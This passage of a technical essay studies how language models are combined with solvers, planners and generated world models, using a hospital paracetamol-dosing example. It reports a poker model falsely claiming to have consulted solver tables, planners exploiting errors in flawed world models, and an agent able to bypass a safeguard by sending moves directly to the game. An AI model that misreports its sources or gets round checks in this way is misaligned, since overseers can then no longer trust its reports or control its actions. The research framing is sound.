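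### Who sets the losses

A system without a loss table still trades one error against another. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 576 written cases, including 64 clear emergencies. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recognised only 48% of the emergencies and unnecessarily recommended hospital in about 10% of the other cases. Three newer or larger models recognised 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases. All the models ranked the cases well by urgency, so much of the difference came from how readily they recommended hospital.

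GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the product, caught about 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary visits when it was told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Models followed such ratios unevenly. Claude models adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not far enough, while GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted theirs when they answered without reasoning first. If a hospital wants a particular ratio, a program outside the model should apply it.

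Yamin and colleagues argue that no set of losses is right for everyone, since a crowded emergency department and a remote clinic may reasonably differ. The people responsible for the ward should therefore choose the losses, with patients involved, and sign them. They may not need to agree exactly. At 7.7%, asking remains the best choice whenever the loss from an extra dose is above 13, so a pharmacist who sets that loss at 1,000 and a doctor who sets it at 20 should both want the telephone call.

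### Whether a model's probabilities are usable

The ward's probability comes from hospital records and Bayes' rule. Many systems have no such data and must ask a model for the probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities include all the information they use in their decisions. Across four diagnostic tasks and four model configurations, the models' actions always revealed something about the patient that their stated probabilities left out. Taking the action into account reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The actions still added information after the probabilities were recalibrated.

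High confidence is also an unreliable sign that an answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's confidence predicts whether it will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Stated confidence can still be a better basis for deciding when to decline than the model's own choice. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models declined to answer about equally often whether the penalty for an error was 0 or 100. A rule that used their stated confidence to decide when to decline avoided much of the resulting loss.

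The triage study suggests that a hospital can use a model with inaccurate probabilities if it sets its own cut-off. Most of the models in the study gave inaccurate probabilities but ranked cases well, with a 95% to 99% chance of placing a random emergency above a random non-emergency. A hospital can review some of its own cases and find the cut-off on the model's scale that gives the smallest total loss. This corrects for errors such as a model giving 30% to cases where the true probability is typically 8%. The review must be repeated when the model or the hospital's patients change.

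This works less well when a single error could do great harm, because the cut-off then falls where errors are rare. On the ward, giving the dose without asking is best only when the risk of an uncharted dose is below 1%. If staff check 300 patients whom the model rated as low risk and find none, the true rate could still be about 1%.

### Harms that do not fit in a table

When a possible harm is extreme, a small error in its estimated probability can reverse the decision. If the loss is 10 million, a probability of one in a billion adds 0.01 to the expected loss, which would hardly affect the choice on the ward. A probability of one in a million adds 10, which would reverse that choice. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell these two apart.

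Sun's design allows for this by removing forbidden actions before the rule compares the rest. The ward could forbid any dose that might take the total above 4,000 mg until someone has resolved the open entry. But if every option could do serious harm, a list of forbidden actions may rule them all out. People may also object to measuring pain and death on one scale. The system can then run the calculation with the losses each side assigns, act if they all lead to the same choice, and otherwise refer the case to a person.

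### When people stop reading the questions

Stating the cost of a question in the prompt does not reliably control how often a model asks. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent could pay to ask a question that revealed a danger to another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol switched between asking and not asking almost exactly at the break-even point for its own payoff. Claude Fable 5 asked in 97.9% of the cases where asking reduced its own payoff, although it correctly identified the better-paying option every time. Its explanations sometimes cited the other agent's safety, so this was not simply a mistake. But in another version of the game, Fable 5 asked only 5.6% of the time at a price of 0.15, although the pair would have gained from asking at any price below 0.30.

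A program can apply the penalty for asking consistently, but the penalty has to be realistic. The ward makes 100 dosing decisions a day. If each patient had even a 2% chance of an uncharted dose, the table would recommend 100 telephone calls. The hundredth call should carry a higher penalty than the first, because staff are tired and may answer "no" without looking. If the penalty rises from 1 to 3, the table recommends asking only when the chance of an uncharted dose is between 3% and 40%. One call about four patients from the same department might carry a penalty of only 0.25 per patient. The ward should also compare answers with charts that arrive later, since a rise in wrong answers can make asking more dangerous than withholding the tablet.

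## Handing the choice of action to a planner or solver

A loss table compares the actions available at one moment. When an action also changes which options remain later, the system has to compare whole sequences of actions, which a planner or solver can do by ordinary computation. Suppose the ward gives a patient four doses of paracetamol at the same times every day, on the hour and at least four hours apart, with one dose at 13:00. Only 165 schedules fit these rules, so a short program can check them all. If the aim is to minimize the longest gap between doses, the program picks 13:00, 19:00, 01:00 and 07:00.

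The search doesn't need a language model, but someone has to put the problem into a form the program can use. A model can help with that in three ways.

| Division of labour | What must exist | What chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls an existing solver | A solver for this type of problem | The solver, if the model follows its answer |
| The model writes a world model and a planner searches it | Written rules and some recorded cases to test against | The planner |
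| The model proposes plans and outside critics test them | Programs that can recognise a bad plan | The model, among the plans that pass |

Poker has good solvers. A newly invented board game has none, but it has complete rules, so a model can write a program that simulates it. A business trip may have neither a solver nor complete rules for what makes it good, but a program can still check the dates and budget.

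In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which outside critics check a plan written by a language model. Each critic tests one aspect of the plan, and the model receives the objections and tries again until every critic accepts. Retries worked roughly this way in the 8-puzzle experiment, where they raised GPT-5-Thinking's success rate from 30% to 68%.

When a model proposes plans and critics check them, the system's reliability depends on the critics' accuracy. Suppose 10% of the model's plans are valid and each attempt is independent. With perfect critics, the system finds a valid plan within 20 attempts 88% of the time and never accepts an invalid one. If the critics wrongly pass 5% of invalid plans, then 14.5% of plans pass, and about 31% of those are invalid. Even perfect critics can't produce a valid plan if the model never proposes one, whereas a planner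 that searches every option will find one if it exists.

### A poker model with a solver

Dai and colleagues built ToolPoker after training alone had failed to make their model a strong poker player. At each turn, the model reads a description of the game and writes some reasoning. It then calls an external program once, listing the cards it can see, the bets so far and the legal actions. The program returns the solver's recommended action, the chance of winning and the hands each player is likely to hold. The model adds these results to its reasoning and names its action.

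A single call replaces several separate tools, such as a solver and a calculator for the chance of winning. The same model, when trained to call the tools separately, averaged a gain of 0.5 chips over 100 games of Leduc Hold'em, a miniature poker game, compared with 6.8 with the single call. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but fewer calls leave fewer places for an error.

Training had two stages. The model first learned from 5,000 worked examples, into which a program had inserted solver calls and their results. Reinforcement learning followed, using 400,000 positions labelled with the solver's action. The reward for each decision was:

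R = R_answer + α₁R_format + α₂R_tool

R_answer is 1 if the model's action matches the solver's and −1 if it does not. R_format is 1 if the reasoning, tool call, result and action appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. R_tool is the share of tool calls that run successfully. The constants α₁ and α₂ set the weights of R_format and R_tool.

The table shows how many chips the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B won or lost over 100 games of Limit Texas Hold'em. The first three opponents were trained with reinforcement learning, and DeepCFR is the neural-network relative of the CFR+ solver.

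| Opponent | Before training | Trained, but unable to call a solver | ToolPoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFSP | −53.5 | −77.5 | +60.5 |
| DQN | −188.0 | −82.5 | +63.0 |
| DMC | −144.0 | −80.5 | +61.5 |
| DeepCFR | −101.0 | −70.2 | −5.0 |
| Average | −121.6 | −77.6 | +45.0 |

In Leduc, the average rose from −73.0 to +6.8, and ToolPoker lost 3 chips to CFR+.

Dai and colleagues attribute these last losses to occasional errors in using the tool. Two players who both follow an equilibrium strategy and take turns in each seat should break even in the long run, so a perfect copy of the solver would lose nothing to it. They found that the model sometimes described the cards or bets incorrectly when calling the tool, and sometimes received the right answer but played something else. They don't report how often either happened. Since a player can lose as many as 99 chips in a single game of Limit Hold'em,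 a loss of 5 chips over 100 games could also be bad luck.

### What the language model still adds

A few lines of code could send the game state to the solver and play its answer, avoiding both kinds of error. In these experiments, the game software already stored the state in structured form, so the language model could not improve on the solver's play. The model contributed explanations and could accept a position described in words.

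In Limit Hold'em, GPT-4.1-mini gave ToolPoker's explanations more than 1.9 out of 2 each for strategic reasoning, accuracy and agreement with the action, and GPT-5 gave similar scores. But the explanations aren't independent evidence that the action is right, because ToolPoker learned to justify choices the solver had already made. To create the worked examples for training, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the solver's action and asked it to explain that action as a professional would.

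The version that learned from a solver's choices but could not query a solver during play shows how this can go wrong. In one hand of Leduc, it held a queen, a king lay on the table, and the legal actions were to fold, check or raise. The model had no solver to consult, but it wrote that the solver's tables prescribed calling with probability 1.0. It then called, which was not a legal action.

A related problem appeared when Dai and colleagues gave a version of ToolPoker trained without reinforcement learning only intermittent access to its tools. The factual accuracy of its explanations declined first, while their style remained strategic and they still matched its actions. The researchers see this as a sign that the model had learned the structure of good play. A nurse or doctor using such a system would read explanations that still sounded expert after the numbers had become wrong. A ward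 system should display the planner's own figures beside any explanation and show clearly when the planner did not run.

A language model is more useful where cases arrive as ordinary text. On the ward, it could read a letter from the emergency department and propose an entry in the state record for a 09:00 dose. Once a nurse confirmed the entry, a program could pass the record to the planner, so the model would not have to copy anything.

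### Writing the rules as a program

If no solver exists, a general search algorithm can do the job, provided it has a program that simulates the problem. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, asked a language model to write that program. The team, at Google DeepMind, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and followed these steps for each game:

1. **Collect examples.** The agent plays five games with random moves. It records every state, observation, legal action and reward.
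2. **Write the program.** Gemini receives the written rules and the five records. It writes Python functions for what each action does, which actions are legal, what each player sees, how likely each random event is, what reward each player gets and when the game ends.
3. **Test it.** Each recorded move becomes a set of small tests. One might check that, from the recorded state, the recorded action leads to the recorded next state.
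4. **Repair it.** When a test fails, Gemini receives the error report and revises the code. The system keeps several versions and tends to choose for repair those that pass many tests or have had few repairs. It stops when every test passes or after 500 calls to Gemini.
5. **Write a sampler for the hidden facts.** Gemini writes a further function that takes what one player has seen and done, and produces a complete history that could explain it, including the other players' moves and the cards dealt. The test is to replay that history and check that the player would have seen the same things.
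6. **Search.** During play, a planner simulates 1,000 continuations before each move and picks the action with the best results.

Gemini does all its work before the game starts. Noughts and crosses took an average of two calls to the model, and an invented version of chess took about five. The card game gin rummy took all 500 allowed calls, and the resulting Python code still failed some tests. Anyone who can read Python can inspect the code, and changing the wording of a prompt can't make an error in it appear or disappear.

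The repair loop needs a powerful model and many calls. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 30 games to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write such programs directly. After training, the model's code was valid more often and followed the rules more closely, but games with hidden information remained difficult.

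### Searching when part of the state is hidden

The search algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The ordinary version simulates the game many times from the current position. It records the average result of each action and runs more simulations of actions that have done well, while still occasionally trying the others. When it reaches a position it has not stored before, it usually estimates the position's value by playing random moves to the end of the game.

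When cards are hidden, the exact position is unknown, so information-set Monte Carlo tree search starts each simulation by sampling one possible hidden state. The search keeps one set of averages for each information set, which is a group of situations that look the same to the player. Lehrach and colleagues illustrate this with a three-card game in which the player holds the king. The opponent must have the queen or the jack, so some simulations use one and some the other. Both contribute to the same average for betting, so the search can't plan to bet only when the opponent has the jack, which the player can't know.

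In the ward example, the hidden fact is whether a dose was given at 09:00. If the probability that it was is 7.7%, about 77 of 1,000 simulated nights should include that dose. Using the earlier loss table, the average loss from giving the tablet at once would be close to 7.7, the figure from the direct calculation. The simulation can also cover later doses, which the table leaves out.

The accuracy of these averages depends on the sampler. The tests in step 5 check that a sampled history is possible, but not that it appears with the right probability, as Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge. A patient's chart is the same with or without an uncharted dose, so a sampler that always returned "no earlier dose" would pass every such test, and the planner would give the tablet every time. A builder should compare the sampler's frequencies with the belief in the state record, or draw the samples from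 that belief.

The samplers also treat the other players' legal moves as equally likely, so a large bet doesn't change the estimate of the opponent's cards unless some hands make that bet impossible. On the ward, this would mean leaving the probability of a missing dose at 20% after the patient denied having had one, because a patient who had the dose could still deny it.

### Results on ten games

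Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten games, five with hidden information and five without. They invented four of the ten so that Gemini could not have learned them in training. The table shows how often the generated programs were right on moves from new games, and how the planner did in 200 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves.

| Game | Moves simulated correctly | Hidden histories consistent | Result against Gemini |
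|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 99.9% | nothing hidden | 200 wins, all by forfeit |
| Connect four | 100% | nothing hidden | 200 wins, 3 by forfeit |
| Noughts and crosses | 100% | nothing hidden | 5 wins, 195 draws |
| Generalised noughts and crosses (new) | 100% | nothing hidden | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw |
| Generalised chess (new) | 100% | nothing hidden | 200 wins, 189 by forfeit |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | average payoff 8.9 to 4.0 |
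| Leduc Hold'em | 99.8% | 100% | ahead by 0.8 a game |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | ahead, with Gemini forfeiting at least 99% |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 98.6% | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws |
| Hand of war (new) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws |

The method reportedly beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games. However, the players did not receive a list of legal moves, and a player that made an illegal move forfeited. Nearly all the method's wins in backgammon, generalised chess and gin rummy came from forfeits, so those games mostly measured Gemini's ability to choose legal moves. A program that listed the legal moves might have changed the results without any planning. The wins at connect four and generalised noughts and crosses are better evidence for the search itself.

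Gin rummy shows the limits of the approach. A hand ends with several scoring stages, each with its own conditions, and Gemini could not reproduce them from the rules and five examples. The agent forfeited 94% of its games against a planner that used the true rules, because its own program led to illegal moves or errors. A different sampler, which inferred the hidden cards directly instead of reconstructing the whole history, matched the observations 95% of the time, but the agent still forfeited at least 93% of its games against the same opponent. Even a nearly perfect program does not guarantee good play. In backgammon, the planner using such a program lost more than 90% of its games to a planner with the true rules.

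The results above also depended on an unusual advantage, because the five sample games included the hidden cards and so let the tests check the hidden parts of the state. The planner never saw those cards during play. Without this information in the sample games, the share of consistent histories fell from 100% to 67% in bargaining and from 54% to 10% in gin rummy. The planner still matched or beat Gemini in most of the games.

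A hospital that has only ward charts is in the weaker position. It can improve this by collecting past cases in which the complete emergency chart arrived later, because these show which doses were missing at the time of the decision. Five cases would not be enough, because if one patient in five has an uncharted dose, a sample of five has a 33% chance of containing none.

### Expert rules in place of a solver

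*PokerSkill* (May 2026) claims that language models can play expert-level poker without training or solvers. But its system uses a large set of rules written by experienced poker players, and these rules do much of what a solver would do. The result therefore doesn't show that a language model alone can replace a planner.

Before each decision, an ordinary program assigns the player's hand to one of 23 classes and the sequence of bets to one of about 60 patterns. These labels determine which parts of a library of advice enter the prompt. For 12 situations in the first round of betting, the library has tables that give the recommended frequency of each action for each hand.

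The program also limits how much a hand may risk. Each hand receives one budget for betting and another for calling an opponent's bets, and the remaining amount is:

B_remaining = B(h, c) − Σ w(aₜ)

Here B(h, c) is the starting budget for hand h in context c, and w(aₜ) is the weight of an earlier bet, which grows with the bet's size relative to the pot. Each bet reduces the budget, much as each dose reduces the 4,000 mg allowance. The program uses the remaining budget to produce a short list of reasonable actions, and the model chooses one. A final check replaces illegal actions and bets outside the permitted range with the most cautious option, which happened in fewer than 0.1% of hands.

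This structure corrects errors in reading the state as well as errors of strategy. In one hand from the earlier benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four, with two more fours on the table, but described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair. A program that labels the hand prevents the model from starting with that mistake.

"Without solvers" means that the system doesn't run a solver during play. Its authors drew on years of studying solver results when they wrote the rules, so some of the solver's knowledge is already in the tables. "Expert-level" also needs qualification, because all three models still lost to GTO Wizard's program:

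| Model | Loss alone | Loss with the rules | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 | 75 ± 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 | 124 ± 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 | 83 ± 70 |

The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and each ± is one standard error, the typical size of a chance error. The standard errors in the last column can be calculated from those in the other two columns if the runs were independent. The improvements for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are more than twice their standard errors, but the improvement for Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance. The evidence that all three outperform Slumbot, the former computer champion, is indirect, since they never played it.

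GPT-5.5 with the rules also lost less than the rules alone, which suggests that the model's judgement helped. But the version without a model always took the first action on a list that was not in order of merit. A better rule for choosing might have narrowed the gap.

The result is still useful for work that has no solver. For example, pharmacists could write rules that classify a patient's situation and list the acceptable options, leaving the model to choose among them. The pharmacists would need to know their work as well as these researchers know poker, and it would be harder to recognise a good choice for a patient than a winning hand in poker.

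### Ways the arrangement can fail

**The solver receives the wrong query.** One ToolPoker training example appears to contain this error. In its text, each player has put 10 chips into the pot, but the solver call gives 6 for each. On the ward, a model might send the planner the three charted doses and leave out the possible fourth. The planner would then treat the probability of a fourth dose as zero, correctly calculate from this that giving the tablet has an expected loss of zero, and recommend it. A program should build the query from the state record, including open entries, and the system should refuse to plan if a required field is missing.

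**The model may not follow the solver's action.** Dai and colleagues trained a version of ToolPoker without the reward for matching the solver's action, but kept the rewards for correct format and successful calls. In Leduc, it lost 58.5 chips to NFSP and 72.0 to DMC, almost the same as the untrained model. Access to a solver is therefore not a safeguard by itself. The system should send the planner's action straight to the checks and the approval gate. The model may attach an objection for a person to read, but it should not be able to substitute another action.

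**A solver's answer can be optimal for the wrong objective.** An equilibrium strategy guards against exploitation, but it may not win as much as possible from a weak opponent. In Leduc poker, GPT-4.1-mini on its own won 41.5 chips from NFSP and 60.5 from DQN, while ToolPoker won 11.5 and 18.0. The samples are small, but the gap is in the direction one would expect from the theory.

The dosing schedule at the start of this section has the same weakness. It minimises the longest gap between doses but wakes the patient at 01:00 every night, because sleep is not part of the objective. A planner that maximises pain relief while keeping the *recorded* total within 4,000 mg would be more dangerous. It would never recommend telephoning the emergency department, because the call could only add a dose to the record and so rule out a tablet. More computing power would not help, since the planner is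 already solving its stated problem correctly. Before using a planner, a builder should run it on cases where experienced staff agree on the answer, and ask them to explain every case where the planner's answer differs from theirs.

**Some domains have no suitable solver.** ToolPoker needs a solver and new training examples for each new game. A code world model needs rules complete enough to simulate, and no such rules exist for a military crisis or a patient with an unknown illness. A language model could still write a program to simulate either one, and a planner could search it, but the recommended action would depend on probabilities the model made up.

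A planner is often suitable for only part of a task. On a hospital ward, it can work out the timing of doses, because the rules are short and the options are few, but it can't decide whether new abdominal pain needs another painkiller or an examination. The designer should specify which changes in the patient mean the planner should no longer be used. When one occurs, a program should withdraw the schedule and call a doctor.

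## Testing a generated world model before planning with it

Suppose a language model writes a program that simulates a hospital ward, and a planner searches this simulation for the best pain relief. The program counts plain paracetamol correctly but omits the paracetamol in co-codamol. Random schedules rarely give co-codamol to a patient who has just reached the 4,000 mg paracetamol limit, so testing on them would probably miss the error. The planner would run into it constantly, because whenever a patient at the limit is still in pain, the simulation shows co-codamol as risk-free relief and the planner orders it.

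Serapio and colleagues point out that a search algorithm can use a generated program immediately, provided the program has the rules right. A program must pass an acceptance test before a planner may use it, and this test is supposed to establish that the rules are right. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies how the usual acceptance test can pass a program that makes the planner lose.

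### How an incorrect program passes

The usual test, similar to the one Lehrach and colleagues used, requires the program to reproduce moves recorded from random games. Each recorded move is a transition (s, a, s′), where s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The program's transition accuracy is the share of transitions it predicts correctly, which must be 100% to pass.

Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and smaller models the written rules of a game and a sample of random games, typically 40, and allowed up to five rounds of repair. The same games served as the acceptance test, so a program that passed had not been tested on any new cases.

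This testing was good enough for most small games with complete rules. Programs that passed were also correct or very nearly correct in the states a planner visited. For noughts and crosses, Aguilar Martín checked one program against all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner.

To make the test fail, Aguilar Martín needed a rule that random players rarely trigger and good players often do. None of the five rules he tried in Connect Four qualified, because any rule a planner could exploit also came up regularly in random games. A small chess variant was more suitable, since only 3% of random games reached the 100-move limit, compared with 43% of games between two planners. He added a rule that the player with more pieces at the limit wins, replacing the usual draw. The new rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5%.

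### What one missing rule costs

When the written rules omitted the new rule, language models produced programs that scored 100% on the test and were at least 98% accurate in the states the planner visited. To measure the harm from this omission alone, Aguilar Martín replaced these programs with a hand-written version of the game that lacked only that rule. A planner using this version played 2,400 games against an opponent that planned with the true rules and won 40.4%, counting each draw as half a win. In another 2,400 games, a planner with the true rules won 49.5% against the same kind of opponent. The missing rule therefore lowered the planner's win rate by 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7).

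The problem barely affects the accuracy figure because the figure is an average over all states. Fewer than 1% of the states visited were at the move limit with unequal pieces, but each one decided a game.

Programs written by GPT-5.4-mini did worse. Nine of the 20 programs written from the incomplete rules passed the test, and none of those nine had a game decided by the missing rule in its sample. All ten programs whose samples included such a game failed. The nine that passed won 34.5% of their games, about 15 points below the fair baseline, probably because they contained other errors. All 20 programs written from the complete rules passed, and they won 47.1% of their games.

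Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that planners also exploit errors in world models that neural networks learn from data. On a navigation task, they tested a planner's current plan in a simulator after each round of search. The plan reached the goal in 56% of problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, although the world model predicted a better result each time. The extra search had found actions that looked good only because the world model was wrong about them. This doesn't happen with every planner. In 6 of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested, later plans failed on at most 8% of the problems solved earlier in the search.

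Planning works well when the generated program is right. In a small test in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner scored 7.5 both with a generated program that exactly matched the environment and with the environment itself, while a simple rule of thumb scored 5.0. When a language model predicted the next states directly, planning did worse than the rule of thumb, although some of the model's replies failed only because the software couldn't read them.

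### The danger formula

Let r be the probability that a random game triggers the missing rule. Aguilar Martín calls this the rule's rarity, so a lower figure means a rarer rule. One random game fails to trigger it with probability 1 − r, and N independent games all fail to trigger it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. If the rule does come up, the program makes a wrong prediction, fails the test and does no harm. If it never comes up, the program passes and the planner pays the full play cost. The expected loss is therefore:

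danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

Suppose that getting a rule wrong lowers the win rate by 9.1 points, and that the rule comes up in 2.5% of random games. The danger after 20 sampled games is then 0.091 × 0.975²⁰, or about 0.055. This means a builder would lose an average of 5.5 points of win rate per program tested, counting each rejected program as a loss of zero. After 100 games, the danger falls to 0.007. But if the rule comes up in only 0.1% of random games, the danger after 100 games is still 0.082, which is 90% of what it would be with no testing.

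| Rarity | Danger after 20 games | After 100 | After 1,000 | Games needed for a 95% chance of seeing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 29 |
| 2.5% | 0.055 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 119 |
| 0.1% | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.033 | 2,995 |

N is the number of independent games, so a test on 1,000 moves from 30 games has an N of 30. Running the same games again does not increase N.

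The formula assumes that the play cost stays the same as the rule becomes rarer. Aguilar Martín tested this assumption by raising the move limit from 30 to 100 moves. The share of random games that reached the limit fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of planners' games that reached it stayed between 18% and 28%, with no clear trend. A rule can therefore become much harder to find with the test without becoming less important to the planner.

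*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reports that the formula also held for simple physical simulations. In one, a cart could collect a small reward on its left or head for a larger one behind a wall on its right. A program that left out the wall passed 66.7% of 300 tests of 40 runs each, close to the 66.2% the formula predicted. When the planner used this program, it drove the cart into the wall in every run and kept it there, earning almost nothing.

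### What the formula leaves out

The formula accounts for rules that the test never samples, but not for rules that appear in the sample and that the language model still codes wrongly. Aguilar Martín generated 120 programs for the chess variant from incomplete rules and up to 200 initial games, drawing new games after each failed attempt. All 120 programs left out the rule, even though with 200 games the chance that the first batch contained no example of it was only 0.6%.

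The error messages in the first runs did not show the correct results, so those runs were not a fair test of the language models. Aguilar Martín fixed this and generated 12 more programs, which also left out the rule. Nine of them got only the moves that depended on the rule wrong and reached about 99.9% accuracy, so a builder who accepted that score would have approved them.

Language models can learn some missing rules from examples, but a builder can't count on examples to fill gaps in the written rules. In the simulations with simple boundaries, such as the cart's wall, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the examples included it. When the boundary enclosed a two-dimensional area, they and a second family of models failed in all 156 attempts.

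Repeated testing also gives a faulty program more chances to pass. In the runs that started with 120 games, 9 of 40 programs eventually got 100% on a fresh batch that did not trigger the rule. The chance of drawing such a batch was 4.6% on one try but about 28% over seven. After repair, a program that failed a batch should have to pass that same batch as well as a new one.

A separate acceptance sample helps if the program must match both that sample and the games used for writing and repair. With 40 games in each set, a program that is missing a rule that comes up in 2.5% of games passes both only 13% of the time, compared with 36% for the first set alone. Some newer systems already hold back test cases in this way. For instance, *Mind-Studio* (2026) chooses between generated programs by testing them on recorded moves that it had set aside.

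How much an error in the world model hurts performance also depends on the planner. A second planning algorithm lost almost no performance on the cart task because its search rarely reached the wall. A better search could make a previously harmless error harmful, so a builder who changes the planner should test the world model again.

### Errors about who knows what

In a game with hidden information, the program must also work out what a player can infer from what they have seen. Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon to show how a test can miss an error in this part of the program. Each of the two players has a secret type, 0 or 1, and takes eight turns. On every turn, the player's type determines which of two moves is safe, and the other move loses immediately. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type. A player who guesses right beats one who guesses wrong, and otherwise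 the game is a draw.

In a game where a single safe move reveals a player's type, a planner that reasons correctly always guesses right. Aguilar Martín wrote a faulty program by hand that inferred the opponent's type correctly until the final guess, then reversed its inference. He found no mismatches in 8,156 checks of its inferences across 2,000 random games, but the planner that used it lost all 1,200 of its games. When both sides inferred correctly, all 1,200 games were draws.

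Random players survive all 16 turns only once in about 65,500 games, so a test of 2,000 random games has a 97% chance of never reaching the final guess. Good players reach it every time. If 2,000 new random games reveal no error, a builder can still be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of random games would reveal one. That bound is correct for Beacon, but it doesn't help a planner that reaches the error in every game.

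A test of inferences missed Beacon's error. A test that checks only transitions would also miss it, however many games it used, because a transition records the full state before and after a move but not which parts of that state each player could see. Two games can therefore have identical transitions but hide different facts from the players. In POMDP terms, a transition test checks the transition probabilities T and perhaps the rewards R, but not the observations Ω or their probabilities O.

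Aguilar Martín tested generated world models on a version of noughts and crosses in which neither player can see the centre square. He asked for two programs, one with this rule in the instructions and one without it. Both predicted every transition correctly. But the program written without the rule showed players the right view of the board only 2% of the time and inferred the correct set of possible boards 18% of the time, compared with 100% on both measures for the program written with it.

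A simulation of the ward would have the same fault if it assumed that the ward chart always includes doses from the emergency department. Complete records of past doses would not expose this assumption, because they list what the patient received, not what the ward chart showed at the time of the decision. Lehrach and colleagues test observations and inferred histories as well as transitions, but they take their test cases from random play, so an error like Beacon's could still go undetected.

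One well-chosen game exposed the faulty program. Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner, which used the true rules and correct inferences. That game reached the final guess, and the new test found 4 mismatches in 8,190 checks. The faulty program did not choose the moves, so its errors could not keep the game from reaching positions where they would show.

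A direct search for errors also worked. A program compared the faulty inferences with the correct ones, starting with the deepest positions it could reach, and found a mismatch after examining 17 positions. Beacon is unusually easy to search because every unsafe move ends the game, so there is only one way forward. In most games, the number of positions grows too quickly for a complete search.

### An acceptance procedure

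These results suggest the following order of work.

1. Complete the written rules before generating the program. With the tiebreak rule in its instructions, GPT-5.4-mini coded it correctly at the first attempt. With 54 real examples in place of the written rule, neither it nor the larger model included the rule. On the ward, a pharmacist would list every product that contains paracetamol and the limits for patients with a low body weight. Each written rule should also have at least one test case that triggers it, because random cases may not.
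2. Test on situations that the planner reaches. First stop changing the program, then let the planner use it on new cases and record every state its search examines, including those it only simulates. Compare the program's predictions in those states with a trusted source. Add cases from a trusted planner or an experienced pharmacist, because a planner may never try an action that the program wrongly treats as harmful. Examine every mismatch separately and don't rely on the average. *Tycho* (2026) also checks winning and fatal outcomes separately, because a program can predict movement correctly and still misidentify the goal or a hazard.
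3. Search for counterexamples, starting near the limits in the rules. For four daily doses on the hour, including one at 13:00, there are only 1,771 possible sets of times. A short program can compare the simulation's verdict on every one with the four-hour rule. If a search is too large to complete, the report should say how far it went, since finding nothing in part of the space is not proof.
4. Test hidden-state inference separately. Past cases with late emergency charts are suitable, as long as the program receives only what the ward knew at the time. Check its probabilities as well as the histories it considers possible. Include patients late in their stay, because Beacon's error appeared only at the end of the game.
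5. Compare actual play. Run the same planner with the generated program and with a trusted one, on the same simulated patients and with the same amount of search. Then increase the search. If the predicted results improve while the actual ones get worse, as in the experiment by Tian and colleagues, the planner is exploiting an error.

If any of the last four steps fails, the builder should go back to the written rules. The test on planner states can show that something is missing, but the evidence from the chess variant suggests that a language model often won't work out what is missing.

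### Working without a trusted planner

In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the true game was always available to supply correct answers, but builders rarely have anything like it. A hospital with an exact simulation of its patients could plan with that and wouldn't need to generate another. Without one, it has to use partial substitutes, such as past cases with complete records or pharmacists who review the planner's schedules. It could also generate a second program and examine every case where the two disagree, but both would probably leave out a rule missing from their shared instructions.

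The size of the problem in practice is also unknown. Both papers on the danger formula come from one author, who used small games and simple simulations and chose the tiebreak rule because it was rare and important, and Beacon was built to fail. These examples prove that a world model can pass its test and still mislead a planner, but they don't show how often generated models do so. Tian and colleagues' finding makes the general concern more credible, although their world models were neural networks, not programs with a missing rule.

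A builder can continue testing the world model after planning starts. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that carries out a plan one action at a time, compares each result with the world model's prediction and stops at the first mismatch. This check does not require a trusted planner, because the results come from the real game. However, the agent could also send moves directly to the game and bypass the check. The builder would have to remove that route to make the check an architectural safeguard.

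Stopping after a mismatch works best when the first mistake is harmless. In the cart simulation, Aguilar Martín had the planner avoid any place where a prediction had failed, and one bump against the wall was enough to prevent more. On the ward, the first mismatch might be an overdose, so a separate program needs to enforce the 4,000 mg limit even if the simulation has passed every test. That program needs to count the paracetamol in every product without using the planner's world model.

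## Checking each proposed action with a separate program

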